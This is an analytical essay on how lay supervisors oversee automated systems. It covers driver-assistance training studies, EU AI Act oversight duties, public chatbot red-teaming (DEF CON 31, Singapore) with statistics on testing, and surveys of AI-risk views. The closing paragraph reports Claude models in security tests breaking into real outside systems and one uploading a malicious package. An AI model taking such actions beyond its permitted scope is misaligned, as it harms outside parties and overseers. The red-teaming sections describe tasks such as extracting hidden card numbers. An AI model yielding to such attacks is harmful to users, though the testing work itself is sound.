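Drivers of partly automated cars are lay supervisors, because most have no technical training but must take over when the system fails. Many learn what their car can do by driving it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes how new features can arrive in a software update. The driver may ignore the written notes that come with it and doesn't have to take an exam.

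Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, tested how much the description of such a system affects people's understanding of it. They ran the experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American charity. The car was a Cadillac with its logos covered. It could steer and control its speed on certain motorways, but it could not change lanes or swerve to avoid a crash, and the driver had to watch the road throughout.

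The researchers randomly assigned 90 drivers to learn about the system under one of two names. Materials for "DriveAssist" stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility, while materials for "AutonoDrive" stressed what it could do and how much work it saved. Both sets were accurate and contained the same basic safety information. Drivers learned from a printed guide, a video or a demonstration on the road. In the AutonoDrive demonstration, the researcher dramatically lifted both hands off the wheel and sat back.

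After the training, 88 of the 90 drivers correctly stated the most important rule, that they had to pay attention and be ready to take over at all times. The groups differed clearly on only one of 17 questions about matters such as how to switch the system on and what its displays meant.

The researchers described eight situations that could lead to a crash, such as a deer walking towards the road, and asked whether the car would avoid a collision by itself. The AutonoDrive group was more confident that it would in all eight, although the system probably would not have done enough to prevent a crash in most of them. The group was also more willing to make phone calls or eat while using the system. So people can know that they must supervise a system and still overestimate what it will do without them.

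After this questionnaire, the drivers used the system on a motorway for about 35 minutes.

| | DriveAssist | AutonoDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Knew after the drive that the system does not detect cars to the side | 84% | 44% |
| Knew after the drive that it does not detect cars behind | 89% | 69% |
| Time with both hands away from the wheel | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals | 54% | 70% |

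Drivers were allowed to take their hands off the wheel, so those figures indicate confidence in the car, not misuse. A better test of supervision came when the system unexpectedly handed back control. More of the AutonoDrive drivers needed over five seconds to take the wheel (23%, compared with 6%), but the groups did not differ significantly in how many responded within four seconds, the limit the researchers had chosen. Under either name, drivers who had learned from a demonstration were the least likely to respond within four seconds.

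The drive itself made people more confident, including about things the car could not do. Before driving, 27% of the DriveAssist group thought the car would slow down for a tight bend if they had set the speed too high; afterwards, 62% did. They had probably never seen the car take such a bend. Singer and Jenness suggest that a pleasant trip raised people's opinion of the system as a whole.

The experiment shows that two accurate lessons can leave people with very different levels of confidence. It cannot show that training causes overconfidence, because it had no untrained group and did not measure drivers' confidence in their own ability to supervise. A lesson about chatbots that mostly covers what they do well might have the same effect as the AutonoDrive materials, even if it also lists their faults.

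### Teaching drivers what the system cannot do

Drivers can learn a system's limits quite easily, but it is less clear that this changes how they supervise it. In *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding*, Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025) ran two experiments with 60 drivers each. All the drivers learned how features such as lane keeping work and when they are unreliable, for example in bad weather. Some also answered questions and got feedback, or received advice on avoiding distraction and not trusting the system too much. In the second experiment, drivers learned from a video or in a real car, and either watched or practised.

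Every type of training raised scores on a knowledge test, and feedback raised them most. In a simulator, the drivers then faced situations that the system could not handle. No type of training led to clearly better decisions about switching it off.

This does not show that training is useless for such decisions, because everyone in both experiments received some. The first experiment also had only 20 drivers in each group, so a difference had to be about 0.9 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected. Earlier results vary. Zhang, Kim and Brennan summarise a study by Boelhouwer and colleagues in which information from owner's manuals did not help drivers decide when to take over. They also summarise one by Koustanaï and colleagues in which practice in a simulator led to safer behaviour than reading a manual.

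In the simulator study *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system*, DeGuzman and Donmez (2024) compared untrained drivers with drivers taught about the system's limitations and drivers taught about their own responsibilities. When there were no signs of trouble on the road, drivers taught about their responsibilities took fewer long looks at a distracting task than either other group. Drivers taught about limitations took over more slowly than untrained drivers, according to the abstract.

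The slower takeovers come closest to showing that a little knowledge can make people worse supervisors. Perhaps drivers who had learned a list of limits relaxed when a situation was not on the list, or lost time working out whether it was. But some of the events required no action, so a slow response to them would do no harm. The study also did not collect confidence ratings, so it cannot show that overconfidence caused the delay.

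Teaching about limits can have a more useful effect on trust. An earlier study, *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2022), found that both kinds of training lowered drivers' trust in situations where the advanced driver assistance system (ADAS) might not work. The two kinds did not differ in how much drivers knew afterwards or how far they intended to rely on the system. Research on whether knowing a system's limits changes trust and reliance has had mixed results overall, according to *Training to Support Appropriate Reliance on Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (DeGuzman, 2023).

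Such warnings may also fade. Singer and Jenness describe a study by Beggiato and colleagues in which 15 people drove the same route ten times with cruise control that kept its distance from the car ahead. The drivers tended to forget limitations they had learned about but never encountered on the road. Drivers can correct their beliefs if they see the system fail. In an earlier simulator experiment, Beggiato and Krems gave 51 people accurate, incomplete or wrong descriptions of a similar system, and their beliefs became more accurate as they used it. But people who supervise a reliable system seldom see it fail, so they have few chances to correct their beliefs this way.

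People who know a rule well may still break it. In 2016 Jon McNeill, then president of the carmaker Tesla, tried out its Autopilot system and admitted in an email that he had missed exits while absorbed in messages and calls. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote his comment that this was "not a recommended use". They recommend qualification standards for users' understanding. A written exam might help, but McNeill would presumably have passed it because he already knew the rule.

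### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and on deployers, who use them in their work. Article 4 originally required both to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI for them. Since 27 July 2026, when an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect, they must instead take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

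The duty is therefore weaker but still binding. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls it an "obligation of means", which requires effort but not a result. The change may be smaller than it looks, since the earlier wording, "to their best extent", did not require a result either. The EU explained that strict obligations did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. The new Article 4 also requires the European Commission and national governments to support these efforts, and the Commission must publish practical examples.

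Stricter duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring and some safety components of products. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the Omnibus did not change the wording of the main duties concerning overseers. Article 14 requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables overseers to, among other things, remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

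The Omnibus postponed both articles, which will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. It also allows the Commission to limit some requirements for AI in products, including those in Article 14, where other EU product law protects people at least as well.

The studies of physicians and drivers suggest that training alone could meet some of these duties but not others.

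| Duty | Could training alone meet it? |
|---|---|
| Support the development of staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Yes, since the duty is to make an effort |
| Enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do (Article 14) | Largely, if they also get proper information about the system |
| Enable them to remain aware of automation bias (Article 14) | Perhaps at first, but they may need reminders |
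| Enable them to monitor the system and detect unexpected performance (Article 14) | Probably not |
| Enable them to interpret its output correctly (Article 14) | Doubtful, since data scientists also misread explanations |
| Enable them to override or stop it (Article 14) | No, because they also need working controls |
| Assign competent, trained and supported people with authority (Article 26) | No, because the article lists training as only one requirement |

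Article 14's duty on automation bias is the easiest to satisfy on paper. An overseer can know that people tend to over-rely on AI and still accept a wrong diagnosis from it. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study may have done so after a course that included critical evaluation. But Article 14 also requires providers to build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or to identify measures for the deployer to take. One such measure could be to ask physicians for their own diagnosis before showing them the AI's.

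For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, Article 14 also generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If each person independently missed half of the false matches, both would miss a quarter. In practice they would probably miss more, because a false match that convinces one person is likely to convince the other.

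These duties do not apply to private drivers. Article 4 covers an organisation's staff and others acting for it, and the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from deployers' duties.

An employer could test its overseers' competence by mixing outputs with known errors into their ordinary work and counting how many errors they catch. A certificate from a 20-hour course would not show whether they are competent, and neither would asking them how confident they feel.

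## Records of red teaming by the public

Red teamers look for a system's errors, rather than dealing with them as they come up, as overseers do. Since 2023, companies, charities and governments have invited thousands of people, many without technical training, to do this with chatbots. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. Organisers gather a group, give them access to a system, invite them to make it misbehave, and analyse the results so that developers can fix the faults. At a typical public event, a volunteer picks a task, such as getting a chatbot to invent a law, and submits the conversation if they think they have succeeded. A judge then accepts or rejects the submission.

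Volunteers who red-team a system learn a little about it from their own successes and failures. They may then become more confident that it is safe, or that it is useless, than their attempts justify.

### What non-experts can contribute

Public testers do not need to know how to attack an AI system. According to *Reality Check* (2025), they are valuable because they find failures that experts may not anticipate, such as those in unplanned uses or in other languages and cultures.

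*Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing*, by Guo, Venkit and colleagues, describes a 2023 competition in which 52 students and staff at an American university looked for bias in chatbots and image generators. Two participants used approaches that required no knowledge of neural networks. One asked for ten love stories and noticed that none was about a gay couple. The other, who had a master's degree in religious studies, asked about that subject because they could tell what the answers left out.

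Young people also notice things that adult testers might miss. *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (Solyst, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in which 17 teenagers tried to "break" an image generator and two Google search tools, drawing on their hobbies, social identities and knowledge of trends.

Experience of prejudice can help people red-team too. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 South Koreans who had attended universities outside Seoul, which many Koreans look down on. The participants used their own experiences of discrimination to work out where a chatbot might repeat the stereotype.

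### DEF CON 31

In August 2023, 2,244 people tested chatbots at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. They tested models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, according to the organisers' press release, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* (Business Wire). The 21 tasks included getting a chatbot to reveal a hidden credit card number and getting it to contradict itself.

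Over two and a half days, participants held 17,469 conversations and submitted 6,384 of them as successes. Judges accepted 2,702. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, give the acceptance rate as 45.39%, but 2,702 out of 6,384 is 42%.

Acceptance rates for individual tasks come from The Washington Post's *Hackers Competed To Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses. Here’s What They Found* (2024), an article on the organisers' later report.

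| Task: get the chatbot to | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Make a mathematical mistake | 1,668 | 76% |
| Invent a place | 1,069 | 61% |
| Misstate American law | 435 | 45% |
| Overcorrect by treating a minority group differently | 191 | 40% |
| Call one group of people less valuable than another | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

The 76% is the share of submissions that judges accepted. People submitted a conversation only when they believed they had succeeded, so the figure does not mean that chatbots got three-quarters of mathematical questions wrong.

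It was much easier to get false statements from the chatbots than to make them break their own rules. When someone asked how being the world's biggest iron producer affected Qatar's role in the economy, a chatbot described the country's large iron reserves, although Qatar is not a significant producer. An ordinary user with a mistaken belief could get the same kind of answer without trying to trick the chatbot.

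The results are weak evidence about any particular product. Some developers supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied systems with extra layers of protection, according to the report's summary in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). The models are also long out of date.

### Later exercises and user-led audits

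In 2024, the organisers at DEF CON asked for evidence of major flaws instead of single failures. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* explains that entrants had to find flaws missing from the model card, which describes what a model is supposed to do.

That autumn, Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that had helped run the 2023 event, opened an exercise to every adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled. They tried to get harmful advice from a meal planner, factual errors from a travel adviser and spoilers from a film and television guide. The 30 highest scorers could then join a second exercise in person.

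IMDA, Singapore's government agency for digital development, ran an exercise across Asia with the same non-profit. In its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), 54 experts in languages and cultures tested four models in person, and 308 people from seven countries took part online. IMDA told the experts to write as ordinary users would. They still produced 1,335 examples of bias that judges accepted, 86% of them with a single message. About 69% of the examples were in regional languages and 31% in English. IMDA takes this as a sign of weaker safeguards in regional languages, but notes that the testers' language skills affected the figures.

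Some of these examples may not have shown bias. If a tester forces a chatbot to say which of two groups commits more crime, the chatbot may choose one only because it was named first. IMDA suggests asking again with the groups in the opposite order.

In a second Singapore exercise, in January 2026, more than 80 invited testers tried to extract hidden information from seven AI applications. All of them succeeded at least once in English and once in a regional language. But the same message could work on one attempt and fail on another, according to IMDA (2026).

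Prizes have attracted far more attempts. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs red-teaming competitions, reports that people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in a month and succeeded 62,000 times (about 3.4%).

In a user-led audit, people who use a system test it repeatedly and report what seems harmful to them. *WeAudit* (2025) describes a tool that helps them compare outputs, discuss one another's findings and verify them. Its developers tried it with users for three weeks. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, add AI agents that suggest what to try, point out possible failures and draft reports. The agents could help beginners test more widely, but people might also stop looking for failures the agents had not suggested.

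### What a clean run or a single failure shows

People who try hard to make a chatbot misbehave may conclude that it is safe if they fail, or worthless if they succeed once. These are natural mistakes for people who know a little about how AI fails, since beginners readily build theories on a few cases. The arithmetic shows that an hour of testing can settle very little.

Suppose a chatbot fails on a proportion p of attempts of a certain kind, and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For 60 attempts, solving (1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 4.9%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately the same result, 3 ÷ 60 = 5%.

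A tester who sees no failures in 60 attempts has good evidence that the chatbot fails less than about one time in 20, but almost no evidence about whether it fails one time in 1,000. A chatbot with that lower failure rate would get through 60 attempts without failing 94% of the time (0.999⁶⁰ = 0.94).

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 60 attempts | Chance of no failures in 3,000 attempts |
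|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 4.6% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 100 | 55% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.4% | 74% |

Whether one failure in 1,000 is acceptable depends on how many people use the chatbot and what happens when it fails. If people send it a million comparable messages a day, it will fail about 1,000 times a day.

Testers can also reach opposite conclusions about the same system. If 2,244 people, the number who took part at DEF CON, each made 60 attempts on a chatbot that fails once in 1,000 times, about 131 of them would see it fail and 2,113 would not. People in either group could feel sure of their conclusion because they had tested the chatbot themselves.

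One failure in 60 attempts is weak evidence about the failure rate, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04% to 8.9%, or from about one failure in 2,400 attempts to one in 11. If a tester keeps trying until something fails and reports only that failure, readers can't estimate the rate.

A single failure may not even be repeatable. Guo and colleagues tried to reproduce 66 of the biases that people had submitted to the university competition, and succeeded with 53. Their test was lenient, because they ran each prompt 20 times on each of nine models and counted a bias if it appeared on any one of them. For prompts that asked a model to choose between two options, the model had to pick the same option more than 70% of the time. If all nine models chose at random, at least one would pass about 32% of the time. For open-ended prompts, one biased response was enough. But most of the nine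 models were not ones that people had used in the competition, so some of the 13 biases that failed the test may have been real.

Still, one failure proves that a chatbot can fail in that way, a possibility that no number of clean attempts can rule out. A bank that sees a chatbot reveal a customer's card number has reason to withdraw the chatbot at once, even if such failures are rare. A reader who sees a chatbot make one mathematical mistake has reason to check its calculations, but not to stop using it to correct their spelling.

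### Attempts that nobody made

The 5% bound applies only to attempts like the ones the tester made. At DEF CON, people tried one well-known trick 580 times and it never worked. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on its success rate was about 0.5%. Yet the same chatbots failed in thousands of other conversations, so someone who knew only that trick could have wrongly concluded that they were secure.

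The gap can be just as large for ordinary users. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's users write in English and 10% in another language, and the chatbot never fails in English but fails 20% of the time in the other language. Its overall failure rate is 2%, but a tester who knows only English will never see a failure, even in a million attempts.

Large exercises have gaps of this kind. Only 414 of the 17,469 conversations at DEF CON (2.4%) were for the task of finding differences between languages. Google Research's *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* describes a contest to find unsafe outputs from image generators. In the first round, more than 70% of participants were in North America and Europe, and none were in Africa. The organisers held the second round in Sub-Saharan Africa.

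In an earlier exercise, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), crowdworkers made no attempts involving computer code, although the models' training data included code. The researchers also found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the crowdworkers' data.

Instructions affect what people try. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that some instructions named a single risk while others only asked for bad behaviour. They then had an AI model carry out 22,500 attacks under different instructions. The attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm. Human testers may respond differently, but they too will rarely find harms that nobody asked them to look for.

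The attempts must also be independent. A beginner who rewords five ideas 12 times each has made 60 attempts, but if the chatbot handles every version of an idea in the same way, only five of them are independent. The upper bound is then 45% instead of 5%.

Even a wide range of independent attempts does not show how well a system would resist a determined attacker, who can search for an attack that works and then repeat it. Testers who try hard to cause failures may also see many more of them than ordinary users do.

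### Whether testing makes people overconfident

None of these studies measured whether testers' confidence in a system's safety matched how often it failed, so the worry that a little testing makes people overconfident remains an unconfirmed prediction.

Kim and colleagues gave their Korean participants questionnaires on mood, self-esteem and awareness of stigma before and after the session. Participants reported stress but also a greater sense of agency. That sense of agency might make people more confident in their judgments of a chatbot, but the study did not test this.

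The teenagers in Solyst and colleagues' workshop tested the same systems again after a 15-minute lesson on bias in AI, and had better-developed ideas about what to test. The improvement might have come from practice, since no group repeated the tests without the lesson. Participants recorded whether they thought each attempt had broken the system, but the researchers did not compare the teenagers' confidence with the system's failure rate.

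Rejected submissions give a rough idea of how well testers judge their own successes. At DEF CON, judges rejected 58% of the conversations people submitted. In Singapore's first exercise, judges rejected 40% of the experts' submissions and 39% of the online participants'. Testers would have been very overconfident if they had been certain of every submission, but people competing for points may submit cases they doubt. IMDA also found that judges disagreed about what counted as bias.

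The similar rates in Singapore are also weak evidence that experts judge no better, because the two groups worked under different conditions. Guo and colleagues compared their participants' methods with those experts describe in published research and found that the participants relied more on social knowledge and less on technical methods. They did not have novices and experts test the same system.

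A researcher could measure testers' calibration by asking them, before and after a session, how many of 100 new attempts of specified kinds would make the system fail, and then running those attempts. A comparison group could spend the same time using the system for ordinary tasks. If partial understanding does lead to overconfidence, testers who had found no failures would guess too low, those who had found some would guess too high, and both would be surer of their guesses than the comparison group.

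### Public service or show of safety

The main argument for public testing is that developers cannot find every failure themselves. Kennedy and colleagues cite criticisms that in-house teams lack diversity and rely on the developer's own list of harms. In Singapore, people who knew the languages and cultures found bias with everyday questions, which supports this argument. Taking part may also teach people about AI's failures. Singh and colleagues, who interviewed 26 people and observed three public events, think such events can help people use AI while staying mindful of its faults.

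Critics worry that red teaming can become "security theatre", which reassures people without making them safer. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), which uses the phrase in its subtitle, examined six exercises, including DEF CON's, and noted that companies do not disclose all their methods. A developer can announce that thousands of people tested its chatbot without saying what they tried. If the 191 conversations about overcorrection at DEF CON had been spread evenly across eight chatbots, each would have had about 24. A chatbot with no failures in 24 attempts could still fail up to 12% of the time.

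Singh and colleagues also object that the public can test only finished systems and has no say in systems still under development. Volunteers at a public red-teaming event can report that a chatbot gives bad legal advice, but nobody asks them whether it should give legal advice at all.

Feffer and colleagues recommend that organisers publish their instructions with their results. If organisers also published how many attempts of each kind people made, readers could work out the bounds.

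## Surveys of how people judge claims about AI risk

Researchers can check whether a chatbot has invented a law but not whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so they cannot score people's confidence in claims about catastrophe by counting how often they are right. They can instead compare people's opinions about risk with how much those people know about AI, or check forecasts that have since come due. People can be overconfident in dismissing a risk as well as in predicting it.

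In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), about 40% of American respondents thought generative AI was very or extremely risky for society, and 22% thought it was very or extremely beneficial. Only 23% thought it was very or extremely risky for themselves.

### Knowledge, confidence and perceived risk

*An artificial intelligence perspective* (Said, Potinteu and colleagues, 2023) examined how people's knowledge of AI and their confidence shape the risks and benefits they see in it. *Knowledge, Attitude, Benefits, Risks, Barriers, Professional Impact, and Preparedness of Nursing Students* reported that people who knew more saw greater benefits.

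Said, Schumacher and Huff later surveyed 750 people about medical AI for *The Influence of Medical and AI Knowledge on Risk and Benefit Perceptions*: 544 laypeople, 129 current or former AI students, 66 medical experts and 11 AI experts. People with more knowledge of AI saw less risk and more benefit, and so did people who rated their own knowledge higher. The conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so the differences may be small.

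It would be easy to conclude that overconfident people saw less risk, since people who rated their knowledge highly did. But overconfidence depends on the gap between felt and tested understanding, and people with more actual knowledge saw less risk too. If both measures are on a standardised scale, the correlation between the gap and perceived risk is

r(gap, risk) = [r(felt, risk) − r(tested, risk)] ÷ √(2 − 2 × r(felt, tested)).

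Suppose felt and tested understanding correlate at 0.05, close to Verí's pooled figure. These invented correlations all fit the directions that the researchers reported:

| Felt understanding and risk | Tested understanding and risk | Gap and risk | Overconfident people see |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.15 | Less risk |
| −0.20 | −0.20 | 0 | Neither more nor less |
| −0.10 | −0.30 | +0.15 | More risk |

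The study of medical AI therefore doesn't settle the question. The 11 AI experts in it also saw fewer benefits than the laypeople and students did. People with moderate knowledge may be the most enthusiastic about AI, just as they seem to be the most overconfident about science, but a sample of 11 experts is too small to show this.

Studies that rely on self-rated knowledge have mixed results. In *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, when AI assisted health professionals, patients' trust in them fell most among people who claimed the most knowledge of AI and least among the most frequent users of AI. *The anatomy of AI implementation skepticism in Polish healthcare* reports almost no relation between health workers' self-rated knowledge and the barriers they perceived to using AI, with the strongest correlation at −0.08. Interviews suggested that this was because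 some staff knew enough to worry about error rates and legal liability, while others claimed high knowledge but understood AI at the level of popular science. If both groups rate themselves highly, their opposite views could cancel out.

People's judgments also depend on the kind of risk. The Next Web's *TU Darmstadt found the people who know AI best fear it most* describes a survey of more than 2,000 people in Germany. About 43% of those with very strong knowledge of AI expected that it could soon take over their work, a larger share than among people who knew less. The headline overstates this result, because people can expect something without fearing it. People who know AI well may also work in jobs, such as programming, that AI already does well.

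*Artificial intelligence in family life* found that Malaysian parents who knew more about AI saw both more risk and more opportunity in it. *Is Fear Born of Ignorance?* (2025) found that British journalists with more knowledge of AI were more likely to see it as an opportunity.

People may also be able to name a risk without recognising it in practice. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) surveyed 139 students, who rated their concern about 12 named kinds of risk, such as job displacement, and then judged ten applications, such as automated manufacturing and public surveillance. Students specialising in AI reported more concern about the named risks, but they saw less risk in the applications and were more willing to adopt them. The paper calls this "risk underappreciation", though students who know AI well may have been right to think some of the applications fairly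 safe.

Asking people how sure they are of each answer on a knowledge test would measure overconfidence more directly. *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy* used this method to study another disputed risk. People who did badly on the test were not overconfident. They had little confidence even in their correct answers, and their confidence predicted less accurately whether they were right.

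Questionnaire items from IWM Tübingen, a German research institute, could do the same for AI. People mark statements about AI as true or false and answer further questions about how confident they are in that knowledge. The institute also runs a panel that asks Americans six times about their use, perceptions and knowledge of AI (*AI Trends Wave3 Survey*). Repeated surveys like this could show whether people become surer of their knowledge before they change their minds about risk.

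### What AI experts know about AI safety

People who build AI for a living may know little about the arguments that it could cause a catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academic researchers, on how well they knew four concepts from AI safety.

| Concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
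|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to evaluate and control AI as it becomes more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goals | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | The idea that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

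These are self-ratings, so they measure how well people think they understand. In Field's survey, 21% said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, though the abstract incorrectly gives this as the share who had heard of it. By contrast, only 2% were unfamiliar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method.

About 77% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% agreed that people generally overstate these risks.

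Experts who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variance. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Among those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. But only about 23 people knew instrumental convergence, so chance could easily explain that difference.

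A handful of AI safety researchers may account for much of the correlation. Field reports their average agreement with nine statements, and every average is a whole number divided by seven, which implies there were seven of them. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 in industry. If about 87 people answered, these seven rated their familiarity with instrumental convergence two points above everyone else's, and the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.3, the seven would produce a correlation of about −0.16 even with no relationship between familiarity and concern among the other respondents.

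Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they do not know the research. It is at least as plausible that concerned people seek out the concepts. Someone who has heard the basic case for catastrophe and found it weak has little reason to learn what "coherent extrapolated volition" means. Both could be true, and a survey that questions people about their knowledge and their views at the same time cannot separate them. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) therefore goes too far in citing Field as showing that experts disagree partly because they have had different exposure to safety arguments. ("P(doom)" is the probability someone gives to a catastrophe caused by AI.)

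Field's survey included a small experiment in which participants read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, and the four passages had similar effects. This is slight evidence against the idea that people dismiss claims about AI risk because they are unfamiliar with the subject. But participants could learn little of a research literature in under five minutes of reading, and only 87 people got past this stage.

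Experts may also know an idea without knowing its name. About 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, an idea close to instrumental convergence, but 63% were unfamiliar with the term.

Being skilled at building AI evidently doesn't make people familiar with arguments about its risks. It is harder to say whether it helps them judge those arguments well, because nobody knows the right answers. Experts also disagree. Field cites Yann LeCun, who puts the probability of catastrophe at effectively zero, and Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%. The safety researchers were also slightly less familiar with machine-learning methods than the other experts, so people on each side may be judging with only part of the relevant knowledge.

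### An hour on human extinction

A talk at Harvard in March 2026 shows how a brief introduction to one side of the debate can affect people. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke about the book for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation with Soares, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 audience members answered the same survey questions before and after the event.

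On average, people's estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Their confidence in that estimate rose from 2.72 to 3.02 out of 5. The least familiar people changed the most:

| Self-rated familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
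| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Those with a little familiarity also gained the most confidence, 0.80 points on average. This resembles the surge in confidence among Sanchez and Dunning's beginners, but it isn't necessarily overconfidence, because these people had just heard an hour of argument, and good arguments should make people more confident.

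There is one reason to doubt that the arguments justified higher estimates. Before the event, estimates did not differ clearly with familiarity, but if the arguments justified a higher estimate, people who already knew them might have been expected to start higher. Afterwards, people with less familiarity gave higher estimates than people with more. Newcomers may have given too much weight to a case they had just heard from a persuasive speaker, or the more familiar people may have become too settled in their views to respond.

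The study had no comparison group, and everyone had chosen to attend a talk on extinction. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study. The audience's median estimate before the talk was also unusually high, at about 50%, compared with 5% in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. However, the question for the Harvard audience added that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

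A sceptical speaker might have made newcomers just as confident that the risk is small, much as Chen and colleagues' conflicting videos made people more certain. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning people to hear an alarming talk, a reassuring one or a talk on another subject.

### Two arguments that leave out a step

Few people know even roughly how a chatbot works. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults. Only 28% knew that a chatbot guesses which words should come next, while 45% thought it looked up the exact answer in a database. Regular users did no better, at 27%. So someone who says that a chatbot "only predicts the next word" knows more than most people. The danger is that they stop there, because such a simple description makes the subject look easy, and reading easy texts makes people more willing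 to judge a claim without an expert.

People who argue that a language model cannot do anything new or dangerous because it only predicts the next word are inferring what the trained model can do from a task on which developers train it. To justify this inference, they would need to show that learning that task could not produce a model capable of new or dangerous work.

Training a language model to predict text can reward methods more general than memory. A model could complete "the sum of 4,817 and 2,906 is" from memory only if it had seen that sum before, but a model that had learned to add could also complete sums it had never seen. Wright (2026) points out that nobody gives a language model a dictionary, yet by the end of training it has developed a system for representing what words mean.

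The word "only" is also wrong. Developers now train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, and give them more computing time to work on a problem. They also connect models to software that lets them carry out tasks over many steps. When a program executes a model's words as commands, those words can delete a file or send a payment.

The events of 2026 contradict both halves of the conclusion. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Because nobody had solved these problems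 before, the models could not have copied existing proofs.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. These incidents are consistent with the premise that such systems produce their output one word at a time.

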